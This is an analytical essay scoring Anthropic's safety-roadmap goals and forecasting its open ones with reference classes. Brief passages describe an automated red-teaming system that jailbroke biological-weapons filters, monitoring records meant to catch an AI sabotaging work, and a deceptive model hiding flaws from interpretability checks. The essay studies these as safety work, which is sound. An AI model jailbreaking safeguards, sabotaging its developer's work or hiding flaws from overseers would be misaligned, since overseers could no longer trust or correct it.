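Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks the company chose its goals in the wrong way under the old version. It started from the safeguards that would make risk low and found out later whether it could build them. This worked for the filters that stop people from getting help with biological weapons, because a public goal made the many departments involved cooperate. It worked badly for the next level, which required defences against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build those in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He also felt pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because the opposite finding would have had such serious consequences.

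For each goal proposed for the roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to do the work and whether they thought they could do it. Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will probably run faster trying to beat a personal best than trying to beat the world record. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to push people towards the goals, though he admits that these pressures may be weaker than the threat of a pause.

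Asking staff first removes the goals they expect to miss, so a high success rate should be expected, as with company budgets that headquarters sets to be achievable. The question also encourages staff to take the inside view.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a list of aims makes a company more likely to pursue them. But he calls aspirations "weak precommitment devices" because they don't bind a company that later decides to do something else. The old policy's enforcement mechanism was that people would be angry if Anthropic broke it. He thinks missing an aspirational goal won't look bad enough to provide the same incentive. In a follow-up post, he adds that because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, readers can only decide whether to trust it.

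Thezvi also argues that people had relied on the earlier policy. Anthropic employees had cited it when critics asked what would make the company stop. One of them, Evan Hubinger, predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 thezvi put its price at about 0%. Thezvi nevertheless credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old promise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, written after further changes to the company's risk thresholds, he says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

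Karnofsky and his critic agree that the old commitments were unrealistic but disagree about whether a company that can revise its goals will work as hard to meet them. The results so far can't settle this, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without a roadmap, but they do show how often it met a goal as first written.

### The seven results

Anthropic set five of the seven goals in February 2026 and the other two in April. Two of the seven were for "moonshot" security research, meaning ambitious projects that might not work. The table draws on Anthropic's archive of past goals, and Anthropic judged every result itself.

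| Goal | First date | Revised date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch moonshot projects | April 1, 2026 | None | "Highly confident" | Complete by April 2 |
| Write a data retention report | April 1, 2026 | None | "Highly confident" | Complete on March 29 |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | None | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Moonshot phase 1: study work under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" by September 30 |
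| Build a provable inference prototype | September 30, 2026 | None | None | Complete on September 30 |
| Develop world-class internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | "Moderate confidence" | Complete on October 6, 2026 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | None | "Moderate" for two parts, "high" for one | Retired on October 19, partly met |

Anthropic stated how confident it was for only four of the goals. It did not do so for the two it set in April, including phase 1, whose first date it missed by the widest margin.

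Two of the dates are uncertain, including the one for launching the moonshot projects. Anthropic had to choose and begin one to three of these projects by April 1, and set further goals for each. On April 2 it reported that it had done this "by" that day, and its log doesn't show whether it finished on time or a day late.

Anthropic probably finished the policymaker roadmap on time, and the apparent week's delay seems to have been in marking the goal as complete. The company says its Advanced AI Framework fulfils the goal, and Anthropic (2026) dated the framework June 2026. In it, Anthropic asks governments to require testing of the most capable models, outside evaluation and disclosure of incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces the framework as "a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems", which fits the original goal.

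Phase 1 clearly missed its first deadline, taking 181 days instead of the 43 Anthropic had planned. This is a bigger overrun than the thesis students had, but it is weak evidence of the planning fallacy because Anthropic chose to move people to other security work. The May 5 version of the roadmap also gave two dates for the revised deadline, September 15 in one place and September 30 in another (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic corrected the earlier date in July as a typing error.

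Inference is the process by which a trained model produces answers. Anthropic's provable inference project had a fixed deadline and a fairly concrete product, a way to prove that an answer had come from a particular set of model weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. By the deadline, the company had a prototype running on the systems that serve its users. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves some doubt about whether anything was missing. It also renamed the work "inference verification", because there are several ways to get high assurance and "provable" suggested only one.

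### A research goal met early

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty for jailbreaks, and it aimed to develop an internal red-teaming method that would find them at least as well as all the bounty's outside participants combined.

Anthropic built an automated system and tested it against three generations of the company's biological weapons filters, using the same eight questions that outsiders had faced in the bounties. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

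This is the best-documented of the seven results, though a strict judge could raise two objections. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported test covered only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question is also not quite the same as matching what hundreds of people can find together, because a crowd may discover many different kinds of jailbreak. However, Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate", which was the standard it had set, and it plans to publish more detail.

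The company finished 87 days early on a goal it had described as a research problem on which progress "may be hard to predict". One likely reason is that an automated attacker improves whenever the underlying AI models do, just as OpenAI's research intern benefited from each new model. The company may also have set a generous deadline. A single early finish isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if the first is, safety goals may be easier to meet when general AI progress contributes to them.

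### An alignment goal retired

Claude is Anthropic's AI model, and its constitution is a public document that describes how the company wants it to behave. Under this goal, Anthropic promised to keep the public version current, check a representative sample of training data against it, and assess how its models behave. The assessments had to include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic also promised to test its arguments thoroughly, probably by running the assessments on models it had trained to misbehave.

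By October, Anthropic had kept the constitution up to date and reported interpretability findings for all its recent models. It had tested its arguments on misbehaving models, but less extensively than it intended. It had also started the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping may have been a sensible use of staff time, but the lack of new findings is reassuring only if the check would have caught a real problem. Anthropic could have tested this by planting unsuitable data in the sample.

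Anthropic had already changed one part of the goal in July. At first it said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". It now counts the 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic changed its internal text in May and deployed the model in August, the original wording would require publication in August and the new wording in November. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but in this example it would allow three more months.

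### Counting strictly and leniently

On a lenient count, Anthropic has six successes out of seven, including phase 1 despite its new date and missing physical security controls. An extremely lenient judge could also count the constitution goal as partly met, but Anthropic retired that goal instead of calling it complete.

On a strict count, the data retention report, the provable inference prototype and the red-teaming system seem to be clear successes. Whether two more count depends on the uncertain dates.

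| Count | Goals met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Strict, with both uncertain dates accepted | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Strict, with only the policymaker roadmap accepted | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Strict, with neither accepted | 3 of 7 | 43% |

Because Anthropic dated the policy document June, the fairest strict result is four or five. The phase 1 delay matters to anyone who relied on the original dates, but the lenient figure is more useful for judging only whether Anthropic eventually did the work.

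The red-teaming goal also makes the record look slightly better than it should. It was counted in October because it was met early, but if it had been running late, it would still be open and not yet counted. Of the six goals whose first date had passed by October 19, five were met on the lenient count and between two and four on the strict count.

### Goals that are hard to fail

Anthropic can meet some of its goals in more than one way. After the data retention report, it had six weeks to either publish a new goal on data retention or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not, because it had begun a major project on the subject and thought its other internal processes would keep the work moving. Either choice would have met the original goal, so Anthropic was unlikely to miss it.

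One of the open goals works the same way. Anthropic is considering policies that would let governments influence how fast AI develops, and says it will "either publish a proposal or publish an explanation of why we decided not to" by January 15, 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Either publication would meet the goal, so a forecast of success should be close to 100%.

This kind of wording has a benefit. Almost a third of the firms in Jiang and colleagues' emissions study stopped reporting on a target they had not yet met, which a duty to explain would have prevented. But the wording also makes a success rate harder to interpret. Suppose a company can meet a quarter of its goals by giving an explanation, and it meets all of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall success rate will be 70%, although it has become no better at finishing work or at forecasting.

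Other goals were easy because they only required starting something. For the moonshot launch, Anthropic had to start one project and set a timetable for it, and it could choose from seven listed candidates or pick another. This was a reasonable first step for uncertain research, but meeting the goal is little evidence of how well the company can forecast when a project will finish. The later results of the two projects it launched are better evidence, and they were mixed. One met its first date and the other didn't.

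Changes can also make a goal harder. In October Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of its data centres to a broad security goal due in July 2027. If it misses that date, the extra work may be the cause. A fair record would score the original list separately from the additions.

### What "moderate confidence" means

Anthropic does not appear to have published numbers for its confidence words, so readers have to supply their own, and they are likely to disagree. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives an example from Sherman Kent's work on intelligence estimates at the CIA. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had in mind a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

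Some organisations publish the probabilities they mean by confidence terms. For its 2007 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defined "high confidence" as about an eight in ten chance of being correct and "medium confidence" as about five in ten. American intelligence agencies instead use "moderate confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. They state the likelihood of an event separately, so an analyst can have moderate confidence that something is very unlikely.

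Anthropic said it had a technical path to its red-teaming goal that "should succeed if we can execute on it well", which concerns the chance of success. It also warned that research progress is hard to predict, which concerns how much it knew. One reader might take this to mean a 50% chance of success, and another 75%. The phrase "highly confident that we will complete this report" is clearer because it is only about the chance of success, but it could still mean 80% or 99%.

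Readers could avoid the problem by using the success rate of earlier goals with the same label, an approach based on Foster and Hart's method. This would require Anthropic to use the same labels consistently for years. So far it has only two resolved goals that it labelled "highly confident", and two for which "moderate" is the nearest single label.

### Scoring the four forecasts

The score depends on the probabilities assigned to each stated confidence level. A cautious reader might use the climate panel's figures of 80% for high confidence and 50% for moderate, while a bolder reader might use 95% and 75%. The table counts the constitution goal as one failed forecast made with moderate confidence. For comparison, forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

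| | High = 80%, moderate = 50% | High = 95%, moderate = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes out of four | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Brier score if the moonshot launch was on time | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if the moonshot launch was a day late | 0.30 | 0.38 |

If the launch was on time, Anthropic met three of the four goals and did better than the 50% forecaster under either translation. If the launch was one day late and a strict scorer counts that as a miss, Anthropic did worse under both. That difference is too small to support a conclusion about a company's judgement.

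We also can't tell from the results which reading is right, because they were almost equally likely under both. Anthropic met both "highly confident" goals and the red-teaming goal but missed the constitution goal. The chance of that outcome was 16% on the cautious reading (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 17% on the bold reading (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.25).

Anthropic gave separate confidence levels for the three parts of its constitution goal: moderate for the constitution updates and data checks, high for the alignment assessments apart from interpretability, and moderate for the interpretability work. Meeting the goal required all three. If the parts were independent, the chance of meeting them all was 20% on the cautious reading and 53% on the bold one. Using those figures improves both Brier scores to about 0.09. The figures are a reader's inference, because Anthropic never stated a chance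 for the whole goal, but they show that the company may have expected to miss part of it.

Four results would be too few to judge the accuracy of Anthropic's forecasts even if it had given exact percentages, because distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 70% one takes about twenty goals per confidence label. The two "highly confident" goals, an internal report and the launch of some projects, were also unusually simple, and both were due 41 days after Anthropic set them. Success on those goals gives little reason to trust the phrase "highly confident" when Anthropic applies it to a two-year research programme.

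### Who checks the results

Anthropic chose the goals, set the tests and decided whether it had passed. Open Philanthropy's staff also mostly scored their own forecasts, and the likely bias there was leniency about unclear cases. For the roadmap, the clearest risk of bias comes from wording such as "broadly achieved" and "we consider". Anthropic also redacts the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders may not see everything it promised. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can see the full version.

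Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, a related document, assesses how dangerous the company's models are. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on whether AI could speed up AI research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options.

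Anthropic has also corrected one of its own risk ratings. It first rated the overall risk from its models in February as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it later raised the rating to low after finding that the platforms its contractors used had lacked bioweapon filters. The first report had not considered those platforms, much as NASA's first analysis of OCO-2 left out the launch vehicle. Publishing the correction shows that Anthropic doesn't simply rate itself favourably, but honesty alone would not have prevented the original error, which came from something nobody had thought to check.

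No outsider appears to have reviewed the seven roadmap results, though that may change. Anthropic's first Risk Report included a section on roadmap progress. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that once its AI can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research, its Risk Reports will cover several of the roadmap's projects and at least one independent party will review them. An earlier review would be more useful for judging forecasts, because people forget what a vaguely worded goal meant when the company set it.

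### The open goals and the forecast for early 2027

Five goals were open on October 19, 2026. The first three below date from February, and the other two were new.

| Goal | Due date | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | Investigate possible cyber attacks on some products with little or no human help |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats |
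| "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | Complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Publish a plan for governments to support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| Framework on the pace of AI | January 15, 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why not |

The public summaries of these goals give no level of confidence. Anthropic says "we believe we can build" the system for investigating attacks, which is optimistic, but it doesn't say how confident it is of succeeding or of meeting the January date.

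Anthropic makes one forecast about the roadmap as a whole. It thinks its AI might automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met "most of the goals" on its list by then. It also hopes and expects to meet them on time or early.

Anthropic's forecast that it will meet "most" of its goals is easy to fulfil. By the lenient count, it has met four of the eight goals it set in February, retired one and left three open, so it needs only one more for a majority. Two of the open goals are due on January 1, and if each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of meeting at least one is 75%. If the two projects that Anthropic added in April also count, it has already met six of ten. The forecast can therefore come true even if the company has neither the automated investigations, which would help it catch outsiders who misuse its products,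 nor the central records, which would help it notice an AI system or an employee sabotaging its work.

The date is also flexible. Anthropic expects to have met the goals by the time AI can automate research, and early 2027 is the earliest it finds that plausible. If AI reaches that point in 2028 instead, the company will have had another year to meet them. To get a testable forecast, an observer would need to ask about particular goals on particular dates, such as the chance that central records cover all critical development work on January 1, 2027.

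### Amodei's 2027 aim for interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more ambitious date outside the roadmap. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". If researchers could tell from a model's internal workings that it was lying, they would no longer have to rely on spotting the lie in its behaviour.

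Amodei doesn't appear to have given a probability for 2027. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). The two milestones may not be identical, but they are similar enough to suggest that 2027 was a target and the later period was nearer to his forecast. Treating a miss in 2027 as proof of overconfidence would be the same mistake as reading Leike's 85% as a forecast for OpenAI's four-year deadline.

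The aim will also be hard to score. To know whether a method detects most problems, researchers need to know how many problems there are, including the ones they have missed. They can plant flaws in a model and ask a separate team to find them, but this measures only the share of planted flaws that the method detects. Flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find, and a model that is good at deception may hide them.

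The roadmap gives only indirect evidence of progress. When Anthropic set the constitution goal, it had less confidence in the interpretability work than in the other assessments, and warned that the work might not be ready when it released a new model. By October it was using interpretability findings in the reports that accompany all its recent models. This shows that interpretability has become a regular part of its assessments, but it doesn't show what share of problems the method catches.

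Anthropic has retired its constitution goal, which leaves no dated alignment goal on its roadmap while it considers which goals would be most effective. It could add the 2027 aim and specify a set of planted flaws, the detection rate that would count as success, and the probability of reaching it. It would also need to give an exact date, since "by 2027" could mean by the first of January or by the end of December.

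## Choosing a reference class for an AI safety milestone

Two of Anthropic's open goals are the policy proposal on outside evaluators, due December 15, 2026, and the automated attack investigations, due January 1, 2027. Anyone forecasting either result has to choose a past record to start from, and the share of targets met ranges from about 30% to nearly 90% depending on the record.

### How the earlier cases differ

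| Case | Type of work | Time allowed | Who set the target | Who judged it | Could it change? | Cost of missing | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predicted dates | Mostly documents | Days to weeks | The student | The student or university records | No | Small | 30–44% |
| Company earnings targets, 2008 | Financial result | One year | The company | The company | Next year's could | Lost bonus | 46% |
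| NASA projects | Engineering builds | Several years | NASA | Federal auditors | Yes, with a new baseline | Scrutiny by Congress | 60% on cost, 42% on date |
| Open Philanthropy's forecasts | Grant results of many kinds | Half within two years | Staff | Usually the same staff | No | Small | 51% |
| World Bank projects | Lasting programmes | Several years | The Bank | Independent evaluators | Yes, formally | A poor rating | 80–84% |
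| Emissions targets | Lasting practice | Over three years | The company | The company | Yes, often silently | Small | 61–88% |
| White House commitments | Mostly lasting practices | No date | Companies and government | Outside researchers | Not stated | Criticism | 53% |
| Seoul frameworks | Documents | Under nine months | Companies and governments | Outside trackers | Contents only | Criticism | 63% |
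| OpenAI's alignment goal | Research result | Four years | OpenAI | Outside researchers, in principle | Not stated | Criticism | Not yet due |
| Anthropic's roadmap | All four kinds | Six weeks to ten months | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with a public note | Embarrassment | 43–86% |

Open Philanthropy's 51% includes outcomes that staff thought unlikely, and the White House figure is a share of points for public evidence, so neither is a success rate for goals.

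How much time a date allows affects how often it is met. The students in Buehler's study met external deadlines about twice as often as the dates they had predicted for the same tasks, because the external deadlines gave them more time. The success rate also depends on the counting rule. For the same set of emissions targets, it is 61% or 88% depending on how one counts the targets that disappeared.

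The effect of the type of work is harder to isolate. Documents usually have deadlines a few months away, while NASA's builds take years, so differences in the table could reflect the difficulty of the work, the length of the wait, or both. Organisations also miss deadlines for documents. Anthropic finished both documents on its roadmap, probably on time, but only seven of the thirteen companies that still owed a safety framework after Seoul published one by the deadline. Some of those companies may not have cared much about the task.

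It is hard to tell from these cases whether outside judging lowers the reported success rate. NASA's dates and the White House commitments, which outsiders judged, did worse than the emissions targets that firms judged themselves, but the World Bank's independent evaluators rated at least 80% of its projects satisfactory. NASA's auditors may report more misses because spacecraft are hard to build. The effect of facing consequences for a miss is hard to isolate for the same reason. NASA answers to Congress for its delays and still met only 42% of its dates, but this may reflect the difficulty of its projects rather than any effect of scrutiny.

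A forecaster should therefore first look for a reference class of milestones with similar slack in their deadlines and a similar rule for counting success, and be more cautious about adjusting for the table's other columns.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a method for correcting optimistic forecasts in 1979. *Delusions of Success* (Lovallo and Kahneman, 2003) sets it out for executives in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class and finds out how its results were distributed. Next, the forecaster makes an intuitive estimate for the new project and checks how well such estimates have predicted results in the past. Finally, the forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average, and moves it further if past estimates were unreliable.

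Suppose similar systems took 14 months on average and a team expects to finish in 8. If the correlation between such estimates and actual times is 0.5, and the estimates vary about as much as the actual times, the corrected forecast is 14 + 0.5 × (8 − 14) = 11 months. If the correlation were zero, the forecast would be 14 months.

Flyvbjerg adapted the method for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he describes its first practical use, a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a margin, for a budget of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup instead looked at overruns on comparable rail projects. Half of those had overrun by 40% or less, so an even chance of staying within budget required £357 million. An 80% chance required £400 million, 57% above the base cost.

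Edinburgh later built a shorter network than planned and spent £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The project had changed so much that its final cost can't be used to score Arup's forecast. But the episode shows that a city can know about the outside view and still overspend badly.

Kahneman and Lovallo wrote in a 1993 essay that it "should be obvious" that the outside view is more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff uses that passage in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to argue for starting with reference classes, but the passage doesn't test the claim.

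In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on data from real projects. They found that it predicted both cost and time better than simulations or methods that extrapolate from a project's progress so far. The statistical models that outperformed the World Bank's own staff also support this finding.

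*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores in forecasting tournaments by 6% to 11%. The training covered comparison classes and other techniques, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outside view.

Not every test of reference class forecasting has been favourable. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) found it inaccurate for a large Danish project. Buehler's tutorial experiment also suggests a limit, because taking the outside view removed the students' average optimism but did not make their individual predictions more accurate.

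### Weighting past cases by similarity

A reference class normally treats every past case as equally relevant. In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer instead give more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one. If case *i* had result xᵢ and similarity sᵢ, the forecast is

(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose someone forecasting an engineering goal gives NASA's dates (42% met) three times the weight of the Seoul documents (63% met). The forecast is (3 × 42% + 1 × 63%) / 4, or 47%. For a policy document, they might reverse the weights, which gives 58%.

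Lovallo and colleagues found that private equity investors expected a deal they were considering to earn more than similar past deals had, even though the investors had picked the comparisons themselves. They also found that weighting a broad set of past cases predicted film revenues more accurately than relying on a single analogy.

A forecaster who wants a high probability can also misuse the weights by rating the successes as the most similar cases. One safeguard is to have people rate the similarity of each case before they learn how it turned out.

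### One milestone, many classes

Anthropic's evaluator proposal can be classed as a policy document, a goal on Anthropic's roadmap, a promise by an AI developer or a task due in eight weeks. Each class has a different success rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the narrowest class here, policy documents promised on Anthropic's roadmap, has only one earlier member, the roadmap for policymakers, so it can't provide a reliable rate.

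Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that this difficulty affects more than frequency-based forecasts. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief or as physical tendencies also have to say which facts about the case a probability takes into account. He concludes that probabilities are relative to a class or a set of conditions. On this view, we can only ask how likely Anthropic is to meet its deadline given certain facts.

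Disagreement over classes can turn into what critics call "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread between them is informative because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also complained that people use the outside view to end an argument. Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should be a starting point for discussion.

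Freitas-Groff combined dozens of estimates to forecast catastrophe from AI that surpasses humans, using reference classes that included invasive species, past inventions and product recalls. His estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them. The choice of average alone changed his estimate of the share of species that die out when a more capable one arises, from 6.7% with a weighted arithmetic mean to 0.5% with a weighted geometric mean.

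These choices affect the estimate for company goals much less. Four of the records above have an arithmetic mean of 59% and a geometric mean of 58%. They are NASA's dates (42%), NASA's costs (60%), the Seoul documents (63%) and the emissions targets (72%, the middle estimate).

Observers can also test competing reference classes against new results. Suppose one person places Anthropic's goals in a class with an 85% success rate and another places them in a class with a 60% rate. If 85% is correct, about fifteen independent results should favour it by ten to one. Observers can use this test to find the class that predicts best, but not to prove that it is the only correct one, so Hájek's point still stands.

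### Why extinction forecasts are a harder case

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI-caused extinction has no usable reference class. They place events on a spectrum by how closely they resemble past events. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, where the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, and then political events such as a country leaving the euro. They put extinction far beyond these, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

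They also argue that nobody can make up for the missing reference class by demonstrating forecasting skill. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence, using the Brier score, that the other was better.

Company goals with deadlines largely avoid both problems. Hundreds of organisations have set targets for documents, software and working practices, and most of the results are known within a few years. The probabilities are also rarely close to zero, so about twenty goals are enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 70% one. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones more achievable and meaningful, although they mean milestones in AI capabilities and economic effects.

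They do warn about ambiguous outcomes, citing a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast stood at 96%. Because the question defined matching human intelligence as performance on graduate exams, they agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Safety goals have the same weakness if a company can meet the wording without doing what readers expected.

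Some safety goals have less precedent than others. Many companies have published policy papers on time, but no one has built a method that reliably detects deception in an advanced AI. Past research projects are a weak guide for a goal like that, so its forecast should have a wider margin of error.

### A forecast from Anthropic's record

The four records with an average of 59% suggest a broad base rate of about 60%. Let *b* be that base rate and *w* the number of past cases it should count as. If a company has met *s* of its own *n* goals, the forecast for its next goal is

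(w × b + s) / (w + n)

Setting *w* to 10 gives the base rate the same weight as ten imaginary goals, six of which the company met. On the lenient count, Anthropic has met six of its seven goals, so the forecast is (6 + 6) / 17, or 71%. On the harshest strict count it has met three, so the forecast is (6 + 3) / 17, or 53%. If the policymaker roadmap was on time, as seems likely, the strict count rises to four and the forecast to 59%. Counting the moonshot launch as met too would raise the forecast to 65%.

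The weight is only 10, although the emissions study alone covered more than a thousand firms, because the uncertainty is over how far AI safety goals resemble emissions targets. Data on more firms' emissions targets wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. The four records have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Increasing this to 15, since an AI developer may differ from all of them, the standard formula for this kind of average gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.15² − 1, or about 10.

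| Weight of the base rate | Lenient count (6 of 7) | Strict count (4 of 7) | Harshest count (3 of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| 20 | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| 40 | 64% | 60% | 57% |

Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 changes the forecast by at most four points, while switching from the lenient to the harshest count changes it by eighteen. People who disagree about Anthropic's chances should therefore agree on what counts as success before they debate how much weight to give NASA.

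The formula also treats Anthropic's seven goals as independent. If the average correlation between them is 0.2, they carry about as much information as three independent goals. The lenient forecast then falls to 66% and the harshest rises to 56%, because both move closer to the base rate.

### The proposal on embedded evaluators

On October 19, Anthropic gave itself 57 days to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. The proposal is meant to cover who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The roadmap still listed the goal as open in late November.

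The most similar cases are Anthropic's two earlier documents, the data retention report and the policymaker roadmap. If each of these counts double and each of the other five results counts half, with the same 60% base rate, the forecast is (6 + 4 + 1) / 16.5, or 67%, on the strict count of four and 73% on the lenient count.

Much is also public about this particular proposal. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access and reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic has since worked out at least some of the answers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft law that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and would let AI companies pay them as long as the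 fee didn't depend on the findings.

Then, on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an "early outline" of possible legislation, with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. That gives Anthropic a reason to publish on time.

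The part of the proposal on independence may be the hardest to write. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes earlier negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, posted on December 3, thezvi praised the promise of employee-like access but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. These disputes could weaken the proposal but are less likely to stop Anthropic from publishing one.

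From these details alone, a reader might give Anthropic a 95% chance. Lovallo and Kahneman's last step is to move that figure part of the way back to the class average of 70%. In Meadows and Marquis's study, the research managers' best cost forecasts had a correlation of about 0.5 with actual costs. Using this correlation as a rough measure of reliability gives 70% + 0.5 × (95% − 70%), or a little over 80%.

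This is the chance of a proposal covering all three subjects by December 15. The chance that Anthropic declares the goal met is higher, because it could decide that Amodei's essay or another existing document is enough, as it did with the policymaker roadmap in July.

### Automated attack investigations

Anthropic describes the January 1 goal as a system for effective investigations "with minimal or no human involvement". Building that system is an engineering project, so NASA is a closer comparison than the Seoul documents. The average of NASA's cost and date results suggests a base rate of about 50%.

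The closest cases on Anthropic's roadmap are its three technical projects: the study of work under extreme security, the provable inference prototype and the red-teaming system. Anthropic finished two by their original target dates and the third late. If these three count double and the remaining four count half, the strict forecast is (5 + 4 + 1) / 18, or 56%, and the lenient forecast is 69%.

There is little public information about this goal, and none of the twelve entries in the roadmap's update log mentions it. But the log also had no progress reports on the red-teaming system until Anthropic announced that it had finished the system early, so the lack of updates is weak evidence of trouble.

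Progress in AI should help, as it probably did with red-teaming, because more capable models investigate better. The main danger is that Anthropic will again need the staff elsewhere. Stanton reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay could take engineers away from the investigation system or give them more time to work on it.

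We can use the reference class figures unadjusted, since there is no strong reason to raise or lower them. There is about a 56% chance that a strict judge would count the goal as met on January 1, and a 69% chance that Anthropic eventually reports success, perhaps late or in part. If the two goals are independent, the chance that Anthropic meets both on time is about 46% (0.82 × 0.56), even though it is more likely than not to meet each one.

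The wording is loose enough that two observers could agree on every fact about the system and still score the forecast differently. A system that closes 95% of cases without help but misses half of the real attacks needs little human involvement, but it may not be effective. A system that covers a single minor product would satisfy the phrase "a subset of product surfaces".

### What a developer would need to publish

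For its forecasts to be scored, a developer would have to publish a probability and the original target date for each goal, fixed criteria for success and the name of an outside judge. Anthropic already publishes its original target dates and keeps them in its archive.

The probability should refer to one event. For the investigation system, Anthropic might give itself a 70% chance of meeting specified criteria by January 1. If a goal has several parts, as the constitution goal did, the developer should also state the chance of completing all of them. Managers may worry that staff will relax if they see 70%, or give up if they see 40%. The company could reduce this risk by leaving the number with the outside judge, who would publish it after the deadline.

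Fixed criteria would replace words such as "effective" and "minimal". The developer could promise, for example, that its system will reach the same conclusion as experienced investigators in 45 of 50 test cases, with no more than ten minutes of human work on each. If publishing the full criteria would help attackers, the developer could give them to the judge and publish only a summary.

A developer can still change its plans if it leaves the first date and probability in place and adds a new forecast beside them, so that observers can score both. Otherwise, its forecasting record will improve whenever it sets a new baseline, as NASA's did, or quietly drops a target.

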